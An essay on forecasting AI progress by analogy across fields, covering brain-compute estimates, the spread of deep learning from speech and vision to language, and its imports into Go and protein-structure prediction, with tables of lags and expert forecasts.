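In a 2016 review, Shakirov put human-level AI within reach in 5 to 10 years, partly because he thought machines had already matched most of the human cortex. He assigned 15% of the cortex each to low-level vision, image and action recognition, object detection and tracking, and speech, plus 10% to reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). He argued that neural networks worked at about human level on this 70%. He attributed another 10% to basic movement, which he thought intelligence did not need, and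 the last 20% to complex reasoning, tools and language. Since the cortex has a similar structure throughout, he saw no particular reason why the rest should be much harder.

His own speech figures don't fully support the 70%. In three of the four tests he lists, the best network still made more errors than people did. On noisy recordings it got 21.8% wrong, against 11.8% for people.

A network can also match people's score on a test without matching the part of the brain that they use for it. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compared networks with primate vision on three benchmarks. As networks approached or passed human accuracy, their resemblance to primate vision stopped improving and in some cases got worse. The networks may be solving the tasks with different strategies. If so, their success is weak evidence about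 how well the same methods would reproduce what the rest of the cortex does.

The author of *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* ran into a similar difficulty. The post pairs an image recognition network, CoAtNet-7, with the first region of the visual cortex, which has about 280 million of the brain's 86 billion neurons. The network uses 2.6 trillion operations per image, so at ten images a second the whole brain comes out at

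$$\frac{86 \times 10^9}{280 \times 10^6} \times 2.6 \times 10^{12} \times 10 \approx 8 \times 10^{15}$$

operations per second, about 80 times Moravec's figure. The author then admits that the starting assumption fails, because the visual cortex also assembles a scene from blurred fragments and follows movement, which the network doesn't do.

Shakirov also had evidence from language. Perplexity measures how well a program predicts the next word. A score of 27 is as good as choosing among 27 equally likely words. He estimated that people score about 12 at best, and that larger networks trained on 10 billion words might get well below 10. He thought it quite probable that chatbots would write reasonable stories and answer with common sense that same year.

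Chatbots did learn to do both, largely through better word prediction by larger networks, but it took several years longer. This part of the forecast used the target field's own record, and it identified the route better than the analogy with vision did. The 5-to-10-year window ended in 2026 without a system that could do the full range of human jobs, many of which involve manual work. Shakirov had made his case fairly modestly. He called the future of science very hard to predict, said one side might win the debate by 60% to 40%, and asked for a paper that reached a different conclusion.

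### Bees as a check on biological anchors

Moravec expected factories to train robot programs on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own, but he based his date only on the computer needed to run the finished program. According to *Bio Anchors*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks Moravec's forecast was wrong because it left out training.

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that she used six "biological anchors", or guesses at how much computing it took to "train" the human brain. One is all the computing that nervous systems did during evolution, and another is the computing a single brain does before age 32. Three more combine the brain's processing power with scaling laws, which relate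 a model's performance to its size, data and computing.

Cotra's report estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Cotra warned that the numbers were "very much in flux" and that many inputs were still uncertain.

Cotra used animal vision to check the brain comparison. She argued that image recognition models were about as capable as bees at visual tasks while using a similar amount of computing. If her training estimates were ten billion times too low, existing models should fall far short of even a fruit fly, and if they were ten billion times too high, the models should already match primates. This check can reveal an enormous error but could easily miss a thousandfold one.

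*How does bee learning compare with machine learning*, by Open Philanthropy intern Eleni Shor (writing as guicost), examined the claim more closely. Shor used a 2004 experiment in which bees saw a sample picture in a maze and then chose among four others, with sugar water behind the match. The bees had trained only on exact matches, but they could also match by category, such as one landscape with another. They chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Shor estimated that they would score about 55% with five choices. She compared them with the weakest network on the list she consulted, a 2019 network that scored 72.8% with five choices.

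A bee has about a million neurons and a billion synapses (connections between neurons). By the assumptions of a report on the human brain, simulating them takes about $1.3 \times 10^{10}$ operations per second. Shor assigned a third of that to the task and guessed that a bee takes five seconds to choose:

$$\frac{1.3 \times 10^{10}}{3} \times 5 \approx 2 \times 10^{10} \text{ operations}.$$

The network needed about $2 \times 10^7$, a thousand times less. When Shor applied the same advantage to transformative AI and kept Cotra's other inputs unchanged, the median date moved from about 2050 to about 2035.

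She recommended moving it only to 2045. Bees use their brains for much more than sorting pictures, they seem to learn from far fewer examples, and the five seconds were "somewhat arbitrary". Using half a second instead would cut the thousandfold advantage to a hundredfold. Rohin Shah, who edited a newsletter on AI alignment, guessed that a fairer figure for transformative AI would be a twentieth of the brain's computing power. Another reader objected that Cotra's method assumes researchers will know the right algorithm before the hardware becomes available. Moravec's calculation makes the same assumption, and a better comparison with bees wouldn't change that.

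### Computing as a common cause

The best case for these forecasts is that computing power is a common cause of progress in vision and the other faculties, so a measurement from vision can stand in for the rest. Moravec had some evidence for this. He wrote that AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990 because laboratories bought cheaper computers, and more of them, instead of faster ones. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, and character reading, speech recognition and robot driving all improved.

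Later events fit this reasonably well, since someone who expected broad progress by the 2020s because computing was getting cheaper would have been right.

But computing is only part of the explanation, even in vision. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated that better algorithms contributed roughly as much to progress on ImageNet as more computing did. Most of those algorithms let researchers reach the same performance with less computing, so forecasters can combine the two into one quantity, effective compute. Its growth is also hard to predict. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, data from 2020 to 2025 and companies' spending plans showed that Cotra had underestimated the yearly rate.

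The main objection is that each faculty needs its own training data and methods. Image classifiers learned from labelled photographs and chatbots from text, but neither source records the forces and movements needed to control a robot's hand. Most AI scientists Muehlhauser spoke to expected software to be the bottleneck. He observed that developers had probably had the computing power of a honeybee's brain for some time but did not know how to build tiny robots that could fend for themselves. Every allowance for software difficulty he had seen in a hardware-based forecast seemed to be a guess, and he gave such forecasts very little weight.

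Events up to 2026 support this objection as it applies to timing. Machines matched human scores in image recognition years before they could converse fluently, and robots still lack a person's all-round dexterity, although all three fields had access to the same falling prices.

Human-level AI could also arrive before hardware matches the brain's computing power. Coefficient Giving's *New report on how much computational power it takes* compares the brain to an old bridge. A builder who counts its bricks learns how many are enough for a bridge, but a better design might need far fewer.

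## From speech and images to language

Deep learning transformed speech recognition first, then image recognition, and then language processing. Several leading researchers correctly predicted in 2014 and 2015 that language would come next, which seems to support cross-field forecasting, but most of them gave no date. The lag from images to language could be two to ten years, depending on which language result counts as the breakthrough.

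### Speech came before images

Speech recognisers of the 2000s used a hidden Markov model to track which speech sound was likely to follow which, and a Gaussian mixture model to score how well each short slice of the recording matched each possible sound. Researchers had tried neural networks for the scoring two decades earlier. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) explains that neither the hardware nor the learning algorithms of the time could train networks with many layers on large amounts of data.

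At a workshop in 2009, Hinton's group presented a speech network with up to eight hidden layers. Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013), in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition*, recall that it did only slightly better than the best existing single system on TIMIT, a small set of recorded sentences. However, Microsoft researchers found that the two systems made very different errors, which suggested that the network had strengths of its own. In the next test, on searches that people had spoken into their phones, a deep network got 69.6% of the sentences right and the older method got 63.8%, so the network made 16% fewer errors.

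The large jump came on Switchboard, a benchmark of recorded phone calls. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) used a deep neural network to cut the share of wrong words by a third, from 27.4% to 18.5%. According to Hinton and colleagues, the network was trained on 309 hours of speech and matched a combination of older systems trained on nearly seven times as much.

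Seide and colleagues presented this result in August 2011, more than a year before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, so the lag from images to speech is negative. Forecasters could have seen signs of the 2012 ImageNet jump in speech research, but not in earlier ImageNet results. Both fields had used deep networks on graphics processors, and Hinton worked on both. A forecaster who knew this in 2011 had good reason to expect vision to follow, but could not tell whether it would take one year or five.

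Speech researchers then borrowed from vision. They had tried convolutional networks before and abandoned them. Deng and colleagues think the reason was probably that the filters slid along the time axis, and the hidden Markov model already handled differences in timing. Sliding the filters across frequencies helped much more, because the same sound has higher or lower frequencies depending on the length of the speaker's vocal tract. *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014) likewise took its ideas mainly from work on image classification.

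Speech kept its lead in products. Scientific American's *Springtime for AI* dates the first deep learning products for understanding speech to 2012, with image applications shortly afterward. But vision reached human scores first, in 2015. Speech followed in October 2016, when Microsoft researchers reported in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* that their system slightly outperformed people. They credited careful engineering of networks whose basic structures had "been well known for a long period".

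Earlier that year, Shakirov had written that speech recognition had every chance of passing human level in 2016. He based this on past progress in speech recognition itself, including a fall in Google's word error rate from 23% in 2013 to 8% in 2015. One of the most accurate dates in this history therefore came from a baseline forecast, although he had looked at different recordings from Microsoft's.

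### Five possible dates for language

Microsoft demonstrated Mandarin speech translation in Tianjin in 2012, but Markoff credits deep learning only with improving the speech recognition. Neural networks that did the translating themselves became competitive two years later.

Researchers usually score translations with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with human translations, on a scale of 0 to 100. GLUE, another test in the table below, averages scores on several language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The lags are counted in whole months from Seide and colleagues' speech result in August 2011 and from AlexNet's win in October 2012.

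| Language milestone | Date | Measured result | Years after speech | Years after AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural translation becomes competitive | September 2014 | English–French BLEU of 34.8, against 33.3 for a standard older system | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Google Translate starts to switch to neural networks | September 2016 | About 60% fewer errors than Google's older system | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| BERT, Google's pretrained language model | October 2018 | GLUE score of 80.5, up from 72.8 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
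| GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model | May 2020 | 86% correct at supplying a passage's last word, up from 68% | 8.8 | 7.6 |
| ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot | November 2022 | A million users within five days | 11.3 | 10.1 |

For this one pair of fields, changing only the milestones produces lags that span almost the same range as the 80% interval calculated earlier from five invented lags.

If a breakthrough has to change the methods of most of its field, the best match for AlexNet in language is BERT in 2018, which makes the lag about six years. AlexNet was a benchmark result that made most of its field change methods. BERT set records on many tasks at once, and most language researchers soon built on it or on models like it. ChatGPT is a worse match because it was a product, so its lag includes the time OpenAI needed to turn a model into something the public could use. The 2014 translation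 result was on a benchmark, but it beat a standard system by only 1.5 points. Google's 2016 result was a much larger improvement, as judged by human raters on simple, isolated sentences, but it covered only translation. For translation alone, the lag is about four years.

BLEU is also a risky basis for dating human-level translation. Shakirov cites a Chinese–English test on which a human translation scored 35.8 and a neural network scored 40.1, although machines didn't translate better than people in 2016. The network's developers had raised its score from 33.2 just by training it directly for the translation measure instead of for the likelihood of the correct words. A forecaster who relied on BLEU would have announced human-level translation far too early.

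### What researchers expected

Deng and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the lessons from speech were "likely to be relevant" to language processing, among many other tasks. This prediction about whether the lessons would apply, not when, was correct, but it covered so much of AI that it could hardly have been wrong.

By 2015 the predictions had become bolder. Manning (2015), in *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning*, collected several about natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds programs to handle text. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, had described NLP as a rabbit in deep learning's headlights, "waiting to be flattened". Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, called natural language understanding the "next big step" for deep learning. Lawrence's prediction came true, since neural networks took over nearly all of NLP. It is harder to judge whether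 LeCun was right that language would come next, because a deep learning system beat a champion Go player in March 2016, before Google Translate switched to neural networks.

Manning was more cautious. Error rates in speech and object recognition had suddenly fallen by 25% or 50%, and he gave the example of a new Google system that made 49% fewer errors in transcribing voicemail. Gains on higher-level language tasks had been only modest. He thought this "could easily" continue, because dramatic gains might be possible only in signal processing, where a program turns raw sound or light into labels.

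Nine months after Manning's article appeared, Google's translation system cut errors by more than 50%. BERT later closed 28% of the gap between the previous GLUE score and a perfect one. If Manning's "could easily" means a probability of about 50%, his Brier score is 0.25, no better than guessing. His description of language up to 2015 was accurate, so a baseline forecast would also have suggested modest gains. The researchers who reasoned from speech and vision better predicted whether a jump would come than a forecast based on language's own history would have.

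Manning did better in a disagreement with Michael Jordan, another leading machine learning researcher. Jordan doubted that combining huge amounts of data with "black-box" learning was the right approach to language. Manning found this argument much less convincing than Jordan's doubts about the results so far, and GPT-3 later showed how well the approach could work. But Manning also expected linguists' design work to remain central. He was helping to develop Universal Dependencies, a common notation for grammar across languages, whereas GPT-3 learned from ordinary text without any such notation.

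Only Geoffrey Hinton's forecast had a deadline. In a public Q&A in November 2014, which Manning quotes, he said that the most exciting areas over the next five years would be "really understanding text and videos". He said he would be disappointed if by then no system could watch a YouTube video and "tell a story about what happened". He also expected that in "a few years" a chip in the ear would decode English, like the Babel fish in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

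By November 2019 several systems could write a sentence or a short paragraph about a short clip, which satisfies a lenient reading of the video forecast. None could reliably recount the events in an arbitrary YouTube video, as a strict reading requires. Google's Gemini 1.5 came much closer in February 2024, when its developers showed it answering questions about the plot of a 44-minute silent film. If that counts as success, the forecast took a little over nine years to come true instead of five. A limited form of the Babel fish arrived in 2017, when Google released earphones that played translations produced by a phone and Google's servers. Hinton was still right about the direction of progress. Shakirov quotes him elsewhere as refusing to predict more than five years ahead, so this forecast was within the range he considered possible.

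### Pretraining and the "ImageNet moment"

In the speech networks of 2009, pretraining meant using unlabelled recordings to set sensible starting weights before the main training. Researchers later found that they could skip this step if they had enough labelled speech. Vision researchers used pretraining to carry knowledge from one task to another. They trained a network on ImageNet, replaced its last layer and fine-tuned it, which means they continued training it on a different, often much smaller, set of pictures.

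Pretraining works in vision because the early layers detect edges and simple patterns, which are useful for almost any visual task. *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived* (Ruder, 2018) cites research from 2014 in which pretraining gave good results with as few as one positive example per category. By 2018, most vision projects started from a pretrained network.

Language researchers had a weaker form of pretraining. From 2013 they commonly used word vectors, lists of numbers that a program learns from a large body of text so that words with similar uses get similar lists. But these filled only the first layer of a network, and the other layers still had to learn from scratch how words combine. Ruder compares this to giving an image network only its edge detectors. On most tasks with little training data, word vectors improved results by two to three percentage points.

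In 2018, three systems (ELMo, ULMFiT and the OpenAI transformer) pretrained whole networks on language modelling, the task of predicting a word from the words before or around it. Ruder's example is the unfinished sentence "The service was poor, but the food was". Predicting "delicious" requires knowing that an adjective fits, that people use this one about food, and that "but" signals a contrast with "poor". The text already contains the correct answer, so no one has to label the data.

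Language modelling had a major advantage over the other tasks Ruder considered as a possible ImageNet for language, because it could use any text. A popular reading comprehension dataset had a little over 100,000 questions. Another dataset had 570,000 pairs of sentences, and a program had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. But the people who wrote the pairs had left clues in their wording, so a program could classify about 67% of them without seeing the first sentence. Translation offered about 40 million sentence pairs for English and French, but far fewer for most languages.

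In *The Gradient*'s *Perspectives* section on 8 July 2018, Ruder argued that language had reached its "ImageNet moment" because new pretrained models were doing for language what pretrained ImageNet networks had done for vision. ELMo, for example, improved on the best previous results by 10–20% in many cases. He predicted that within a year NLP practitioners would very likely download pretrained language models instead of word vectors. His forecast was right: Google publicly released BERT that autumn, and it quickly became a standard starting point.

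Ruder's forecast relied heavily on results already achieved in language, which he knew unusually well as a co-developer of ULMFiT. He used vision to predict the likely next step, which was that most people would start from good pretrained networks once these were available. Vision was a useful guide to how quickly a method would spread after it worked, but not to when language would get such a method.

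The history of pretraining shows why that date was hard to predict. The language models of 2018 came four years after the vision research that Ruder cites. Researchers had proposed pretraining a language model in 2015, but for three years it was unclear whether one such model could help with many tasks. According to *A Review of the Neural History of Natural Language Processing*, Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston pioneered pretrained word vectors and convolutional networks for text in 2008, four years before AlexNet, but most of the field adopted them only much later.

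### The transformer

Most neural translation systems before 2017 were recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and update an internal summary after each word. The summary tends to lose details from early in a long text. Training is also slow, because the network must finish each word before starting the next, and graphics processors are fast only when they do many calculations at once.

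In 2014 translation researchers added a mechanism called attention, which let a network look back at every word of the original sentence while it produced each word of the translation. Three years later a team at Google built a network, the transformer, that used attention in place of recurrence. For each word, it computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update a word with query $q$, it compares $q$ with the key $k_j$ of every word $j$ in view, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values $v_j$:

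$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j,$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. Suppose that in Ruder's sentence the last word has a score of 2 with "food", 1 with "but" and 0 with "poor", and ignore the other words. The weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the updated word carries mostly information about food. The network does this for all words at the same time, many times over in successive layers, and training sets the numbers that produce the queries, keys and values.

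The first transformer beat the best earlier English–German translation results by about two BLEU points. Its larger effect was to let developers train much bigger models on much more text, because it could process many words in parallel during training. BERT, GPT-3 and ChatGPT are all built on it.

Language research certainly borrowed some things directly from vision. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three creators, also co-wrote the 2014 translation paper. The transformer's layers use shortcut connections, which vision researchers had popularized in 2015 for training very deep networks. Pretraining in language also followed vision's example.

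The answer also depends on which milestone counts as the breakthrough in language. If it is the pretrained language model, the field mainly lacked a suitable training task and the practice of pretraining a whole network, which vision had shown to work. ELMo and ULMFiT got their results with recurrent networks, which predate AlexNet. If the breakthrough is GPT-3 or ChatGPT, the transformer, which came out of translation research, was essential in practice. A forecaster in 2013 who knew everything about vision could have expected language researchers to adopt pretraining, but nothing in vision's record indicated that someone would invent the transformer or that this would take until 2017.

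### From language back to images

In October 2020 a Google team applied the transformer to images. Their Vision Transformer cuts an image into small squares, typically 16 pixels on each side, and treats each square like a word. An image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a sequence of 196 squares. The network has no convolutional filters, so it has to learn from examples that nearby squares tend to be related.

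The Vision Transformer did slightly worse than convolutional networks of similar size when it was trained only on ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million pictures. After pretraining on about 300 million labelled pictures, it classified about 88.6% of ImageNet's test pictures correctly on its first guess, slightly more than the best convolutional networks in the paper's comparison. Transformers then became widely used in vision research.

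The transformer's move from language to vision is good evidence that the order of two fields can reverse. Language researchers had learned the value of pretraining from vision, and they later supplied the network design that vision researchers adopted. The move came 3.3 years after the first transformer and two years after BERT. It improved results much less than AlexNet had, because convolutional networks were already very good at image recognition and there was little room to raise the score. Someone who saw BERT in 2018 could have correctly predicted that vision researchers would adopt the method, but would have been wrong to expect a similar jump in image recognition.

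## From image recognition to Go and protein structure

Go and protein structure prediction are two clear cases of borrowing directly from image recognition. In both, researchers arranged their data as a grid and trained convolutional networks on it, much as they would with photographs. A Go program beat one of the world's best players 3.4 years after AlexNet's win in October 2012. For protein structure, the gap was 8.1 years, and by then researchers had replaced most of the image-recognition methods in the winning program.

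### A Go board as an image

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) explained in IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* why the game was so hard for computers. A player may have more than 250 possible moves, compared with about 40 in chess, and it is hard to calculate who is ahead. A chess program can add up the values of the pieces, but a single Go stone is worth little except in relation to the others.

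From about 2005, programs worked around this problem with Monte Carlo tree search, which plays many random games to the end from the current position and rates each move by how often it led to a win. By 2014 the best programs played like very strong amateurs.

Expert Go players can often see a good move at a glance, and in December 2014 two groups reported training networks to do the same. A network receives a colour photograph as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, turned a position into similar grids. One marked the stones of the player about to move, another the opponent's stones, and a third any point where the rules temporarily barred play. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, used 36 grids, which also recorded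 information such as how many stones a move would capture.

The network then chooses one of the board's 361 points, just as an ImageNet network chooses one of 1,000 categories. The correct answer is the move the expert made, so old game records already contain the labels. Convolutional filters suit the task because a small pattern of stones means much the same thing in most parts of the board. Vision networks usually shrink the picture between layers, but Maddison and colleagues kept the full grid throughout, which makes sense because moving one stone by one point can change the best move.

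The best earlier program that Clark and Storkey knew of predicted 41% of expert Go moves. Their eight-layer network predicted 41.1% on one collection of games and 44.4% on another. Maddison and colleagues reached 55% with twelve layers. One of the co-authors, a strong amateur, did about as well, predicting 52% on a sample. Different inputs may explain some of the gap between the two papers. Maddison and colleagues included how recently each stone was played, while Clark and Storkey left out earlier moves so that the network couldn't simply learn that experts tend to play near the last stone.

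Maddison and colleagues said that the success of deep convolutional networks on ImageNet suggested trying them on Go. Their larger, deeper networks played much better. The smallest, with three layers, predicted 37.5% of the moves and won 3% of its games against GNU Go, a traditional program, while the twelve-layer network won 97%.

However, neither network was the strongest Go program of its day. Pachi, a leading search program, simulated 100,000 games per move and won 89% of its games against the twelve-layer network. Maddison and colleagues then added a search of the same size to their network. The combined program beat the network alone in 87% of games, so it was probably about as strong as Pachi.

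### What AlphaGo added

DeepMind, a Google-owned laboratory in London, built AlphaGo on this work. *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) describes two networks that guide a Monte Carlo search. The policy network predicts the next move, as the 2014 networks did, and its accuracy rose to 57% after training on 30 million expert moves. The value network estimates who will win from a given position.

Imitating experts would not have been enough to beat them, so DeepMind had versions of the policy network play one another and used reinforcement learning to make winning moves more likely. DeepMind also trained the value network on positions from these self-play games, since the winners were known.

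During a search, AlphaGo explores the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1 + N(a)}.$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average result of the lines that began with $a$, $P(a)$ is the probability the policy network gave the move, $N(a)$ is how often the search has tried it, and $c$ is a constant. Suppose $c$ is 1 and the search has made 100 tries. Move A has averaged 0.55 over 79 tries and has a policy probability of 0.4, so it scores $0.55 + 0.4 \times 10/80 = 0.60$. Move B has averaged 0.45 over 4 tries and has a probability of 0.1, but it scores $0.45 + 0.1 \times 10/5 = 0.65$, so the program tries B next. As a move's tries add up, its second term shrinks. The network borrowed from vision therefore guides which moves the search tries first, but the results can later outweigh its probabilities.

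In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to nil. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) reports that it also won 99.8% of its games against other programs. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one.

The timing of AlphaGo's success depended heavily on how much DeepMind was willing to spend. Brundage notes in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that 15 to 20 people worked on the program, far more than on any earlier Go program he knew of, and that its largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. With a single graphics processor, it would have been only slightly stronger than the best existing programs. A forecaster could not have predicted from the ImageNet results that a company would spend this much on a board game in 2015.

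Go programs had also made most of their progress through search, before they adopted neural networks. AI Impacts estimates that they took over 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level. Methods from image recognition contributed only the last part of that progress, from strong amateur to champion.

### What experts had forecast

Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought a win like the one over Fan Hui was at least ten years away. Some experts did think so, but Brundage argues that this impression came from a selective sample of opinions. Four forecasts with dates show how much they varied:

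| Forecaster | When | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Levy, chess master and writer on computer games | After 1994 | World champion level by about 2035 | About 19 years too late |
| Hiroshi Yamashita, Go programmer | 2011 | Superhuman play in 4 years | About 1 year too early |
| Rémi Coulom, creator of the Go program Crazy Stone | Spring 2014 | A win without a handicap in "maybe ten years" | About 9 years too late |
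| Michael Bowling, games researcher | January 2015 | Superhuman play within 5 years | Correct |

Yamashita made a baseline forecast by extending the past improvement of Go programs. It was the best of the three made before the 2014 papers, though partly by luck. Brundage points out that progress slowed after 2011, so Yamashita would probably have chosen a later date if he had repeated the calculation in early 2015.

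Levy had a good record in chess, where he had correctly picked 1997 as the year a computer would beat the world champion. In HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, he explained why he chose a much later date, 2035, for Go. Go experts often say that one side's stones have "better shape" but can't explain what they mean, so he did not see how programmers could make rapid progress. People can't fully explain how they recognise a strawberry either, yet AlexNet had learned to recognise one from examples. In 2012, this comparison was a good reason to doubt Levy's forecast, but it didn't provide a new date.

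Few specialists seem to have inferred from progress in image recognition that Go would soon follow. At an event for Alan Turing's centenary in June 2012, a few months before AlexNet's win, a moderator asked an audience of eminent computer scientists when computers would win at Go. Only one person said less than ten years, although the question was confusingly worded. By July 2014 the image recognition results were well known, yet Schaeffer and colleagues still expected programs to reach the top level by refining random search with "a dash of knowledge". Their article didn't mention neural networks as a way to reach that level. Schaeffer did find it plausible that a computer would soon beat the grand masters, which he had once thought wouldn't happen in his lifetime.

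The papers of December 2014 gave much better warning. On 11 December a programmer's blog post, *Deep learning for… Go* (2014), asked what would happen if Clark and Storkey's network were combined with a deep search. Five days later, American Go E-Journal's *Scottish Neural Network Takes Computer Go to Next Level* (2014) repeated MIT Technology Review's view that human defeat was "only a matter of time". *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* noted in its conclusion that its network misjudged large groups of stones, which search handles well, and that combining the two should produce considerably stronger programs.

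Go players thus had ten months' notice before the Fan Hui match and fifteen before Lee Sedol's, but no indication of when either would happen. Bowling's answer a month later suggests that specialists could estimate the timing better. The four researchers who wrote the second paper were best placed to predict it, because they all went on to work on AlphaGo and knew both what the network could do and how much effort was going into the next version.

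### A protein as an image

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. Measuring the shape in a laboratory can take months or years, so biologists have long wanted to compute it from the sequence of residues. A useful intermediate step is a contact map, which *Deep Learning for Genomics* (2018) describes as a grid of ones and zeros showing which residues are close together in the folded protein. Each residue has its own row and column.

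A chain of 200 residues has 19,900 pairs, and usually fewer than 2% of them touch, so its contact map usually has fewer than 400 contacts. The most informative contacts join residues that are far apart along the chain, because they show which distant stretches end up side by side. With enough of these contacts, a program can compute the overall fold.

The map resembles a black-and-white picture with recurring patterns. For example, two strands lying next to each other produce a diagonal line, which a convolutional filter can learn to recognise. Jinbo Xu's group at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago used this resemblance. In *Accurate De Novo Prediction of Protein Contact Map by Ultra-Deep Learning Model* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2016), they compared the task to labelling every pixel in an image. They also noted that researchers can resize a photograph but not a contact map, because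 every pair of residues needs its own answer, and that the inputs are more complicated than colours.

The most important of those inputs came from biology. Related species have slightly different versions of the same protein. When two residues touch, a mutation in one may survive only if the other changes to match, so residues that vary together across species are likely to be in contact. Earlier programs such as CCMpred relied on these correlations alone and worked well only for proteins with many known relatives.

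From vision, the group took the residual network, which had won the ImageNet contest in 2015. Each block of layers in such a network adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + F_k(x_k).$$

If a block isn't useful, $F_k$ can stay close to zero and the input passes through almost unchanged. This makes networks with over a hundred layers trainable. Wang and colleagues ran one residual network along the protein chain, combined its outputs for each pair of residues into a grid, and ran a second network over that grid together with the evolutionary statistics.

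They tested the network on 579 proteins. For each protein, they took as many predicted contacts as it had residues, counting only pairs at least 24 places apart in the sequence. The network got 47% of these right on average, compared with 30% for MetaPSICOV, the best contact predictor in the field's 2014 contest, and 21% for CCMpred. A folding program reached the correct overall shape for 203 proteins using the network's contacts, compared with 79 using MetaPSICOV's and 62 using CCMpred's.

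### AlphaFold

That contest is CASP, held every two years. Its organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have measured but not yet published, and entrants predict the structures from the proteins' sequences. The best group's precision in predicting contacts for the hardest proteins was 27% in 2014 and 47% in 2016, when Xu's group won that category. Adding another 20 points would have given a baseline forecast of 67% for 2018. The actual figure was 70%, so by then the target field's own record was a very good guide to the next result.

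DeepMind first entered in 2018, at CASP13, with AlphaFold. AlphaFold was also a residual network that worked on a grid of residue pairs, but it estimated how far apart the residues in each pair were, not only whether they touched. A second step adjusted the chain's shape to fit those distances. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, AlphaFold scored at least 0.7 on 24 of the 43 hardest protein parts, and the next best group did so on 14.

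AlphaFold 2 scored much higher at CASP14 in 2020. CASP's main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many residues are close to their true positions. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4, and the organisers regard about 90 as comparable with laboratory measurement. In the hardest category of proteins it scored 87, compared with a little under 60 for the first AlphaFold two years earlier.

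Much of this improvement came from outside vision. DeepMind replaced most of the convolutional layers with attention, the mechanism behind the transformer. It also hid some residues in the related sequences and trained the program to fill them in, much as BERT learns by filling in hidden words. The evolutionary information and a public archive of about 170,000 measured structures still came from biology. DeepMind designed other new parts specifically for this problem. For instance, the network checks each pair of residues against a third, because the distances between the three must be able to form a triangle.

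Someone who knew computer vision well in 2016 could reasonably have expected residual networks to improve protein contact maps, and perhaps something like the first AlphaFold, but not the transformer's role in AlphaFold 2.

### The lags

The last column below measures time from the vision network that each field adopted. For Go this is AlexNet, and for proteins it is the residual network, which vision researchers published in December 2015.

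| Milestone | Date | Years after AlexNet | Years after imported network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep networks predict expert Go moves | December 2014 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| AlphaGo beats Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Xu's group predicts contact maps | September 2016 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| AlphaFold wins at CASP13 | December 2018 | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| AlphaFold 2 wins at CASP14 | November 2020 | 8.1 | 4.9 |

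Copying a network that already works can be very fast. It took nine months for protein contact maps. The time from there to a major result is harder to predict. In Go, 15 months passed between the first good networks adapted from image recognition and the win over Lee Sedol. A forecaster who applied the same interval to proteins in September 2016 would have predicted a breakthrough in December 2017, almost three years before AlphaFold 2.

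### What made the imports quick

Both fields had a clear score. A Go program wins or loses, and CASP compares each prediction with a measured structure, so researchers could tell quickly whether a change had helped. Both also had plenty of data. Maddison and colleagues used 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games, and DeepMind could generate more through self-play, limited only by its computing budget. Protein structures are expensive to measure, but biologists had been sharing them in a public archive since 1971.

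Neither AlphaGo nor AlphaFold 2 had to act in the physical world. AlphaGo chose a point on the board, and a person placed the stone. AlphaFold 2 produces a file of coordinates, so DeepMind could publish about 350,000 predicted structures in July 2021, eight months after CASP14.

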